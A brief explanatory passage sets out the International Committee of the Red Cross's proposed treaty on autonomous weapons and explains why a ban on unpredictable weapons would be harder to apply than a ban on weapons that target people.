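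The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The ban on targeting people would be fairly easy to apply, because a weapon's design and orders usually show whether it is meant to do so. It would be much harder to apply the ban on unpredictable weapons, because even a complex weapon may behave predictably nearly all the time. Experts would have to decide how much evidence of predictability is enough, and each government would probably have to rely on other governments' test results, which are often secret.
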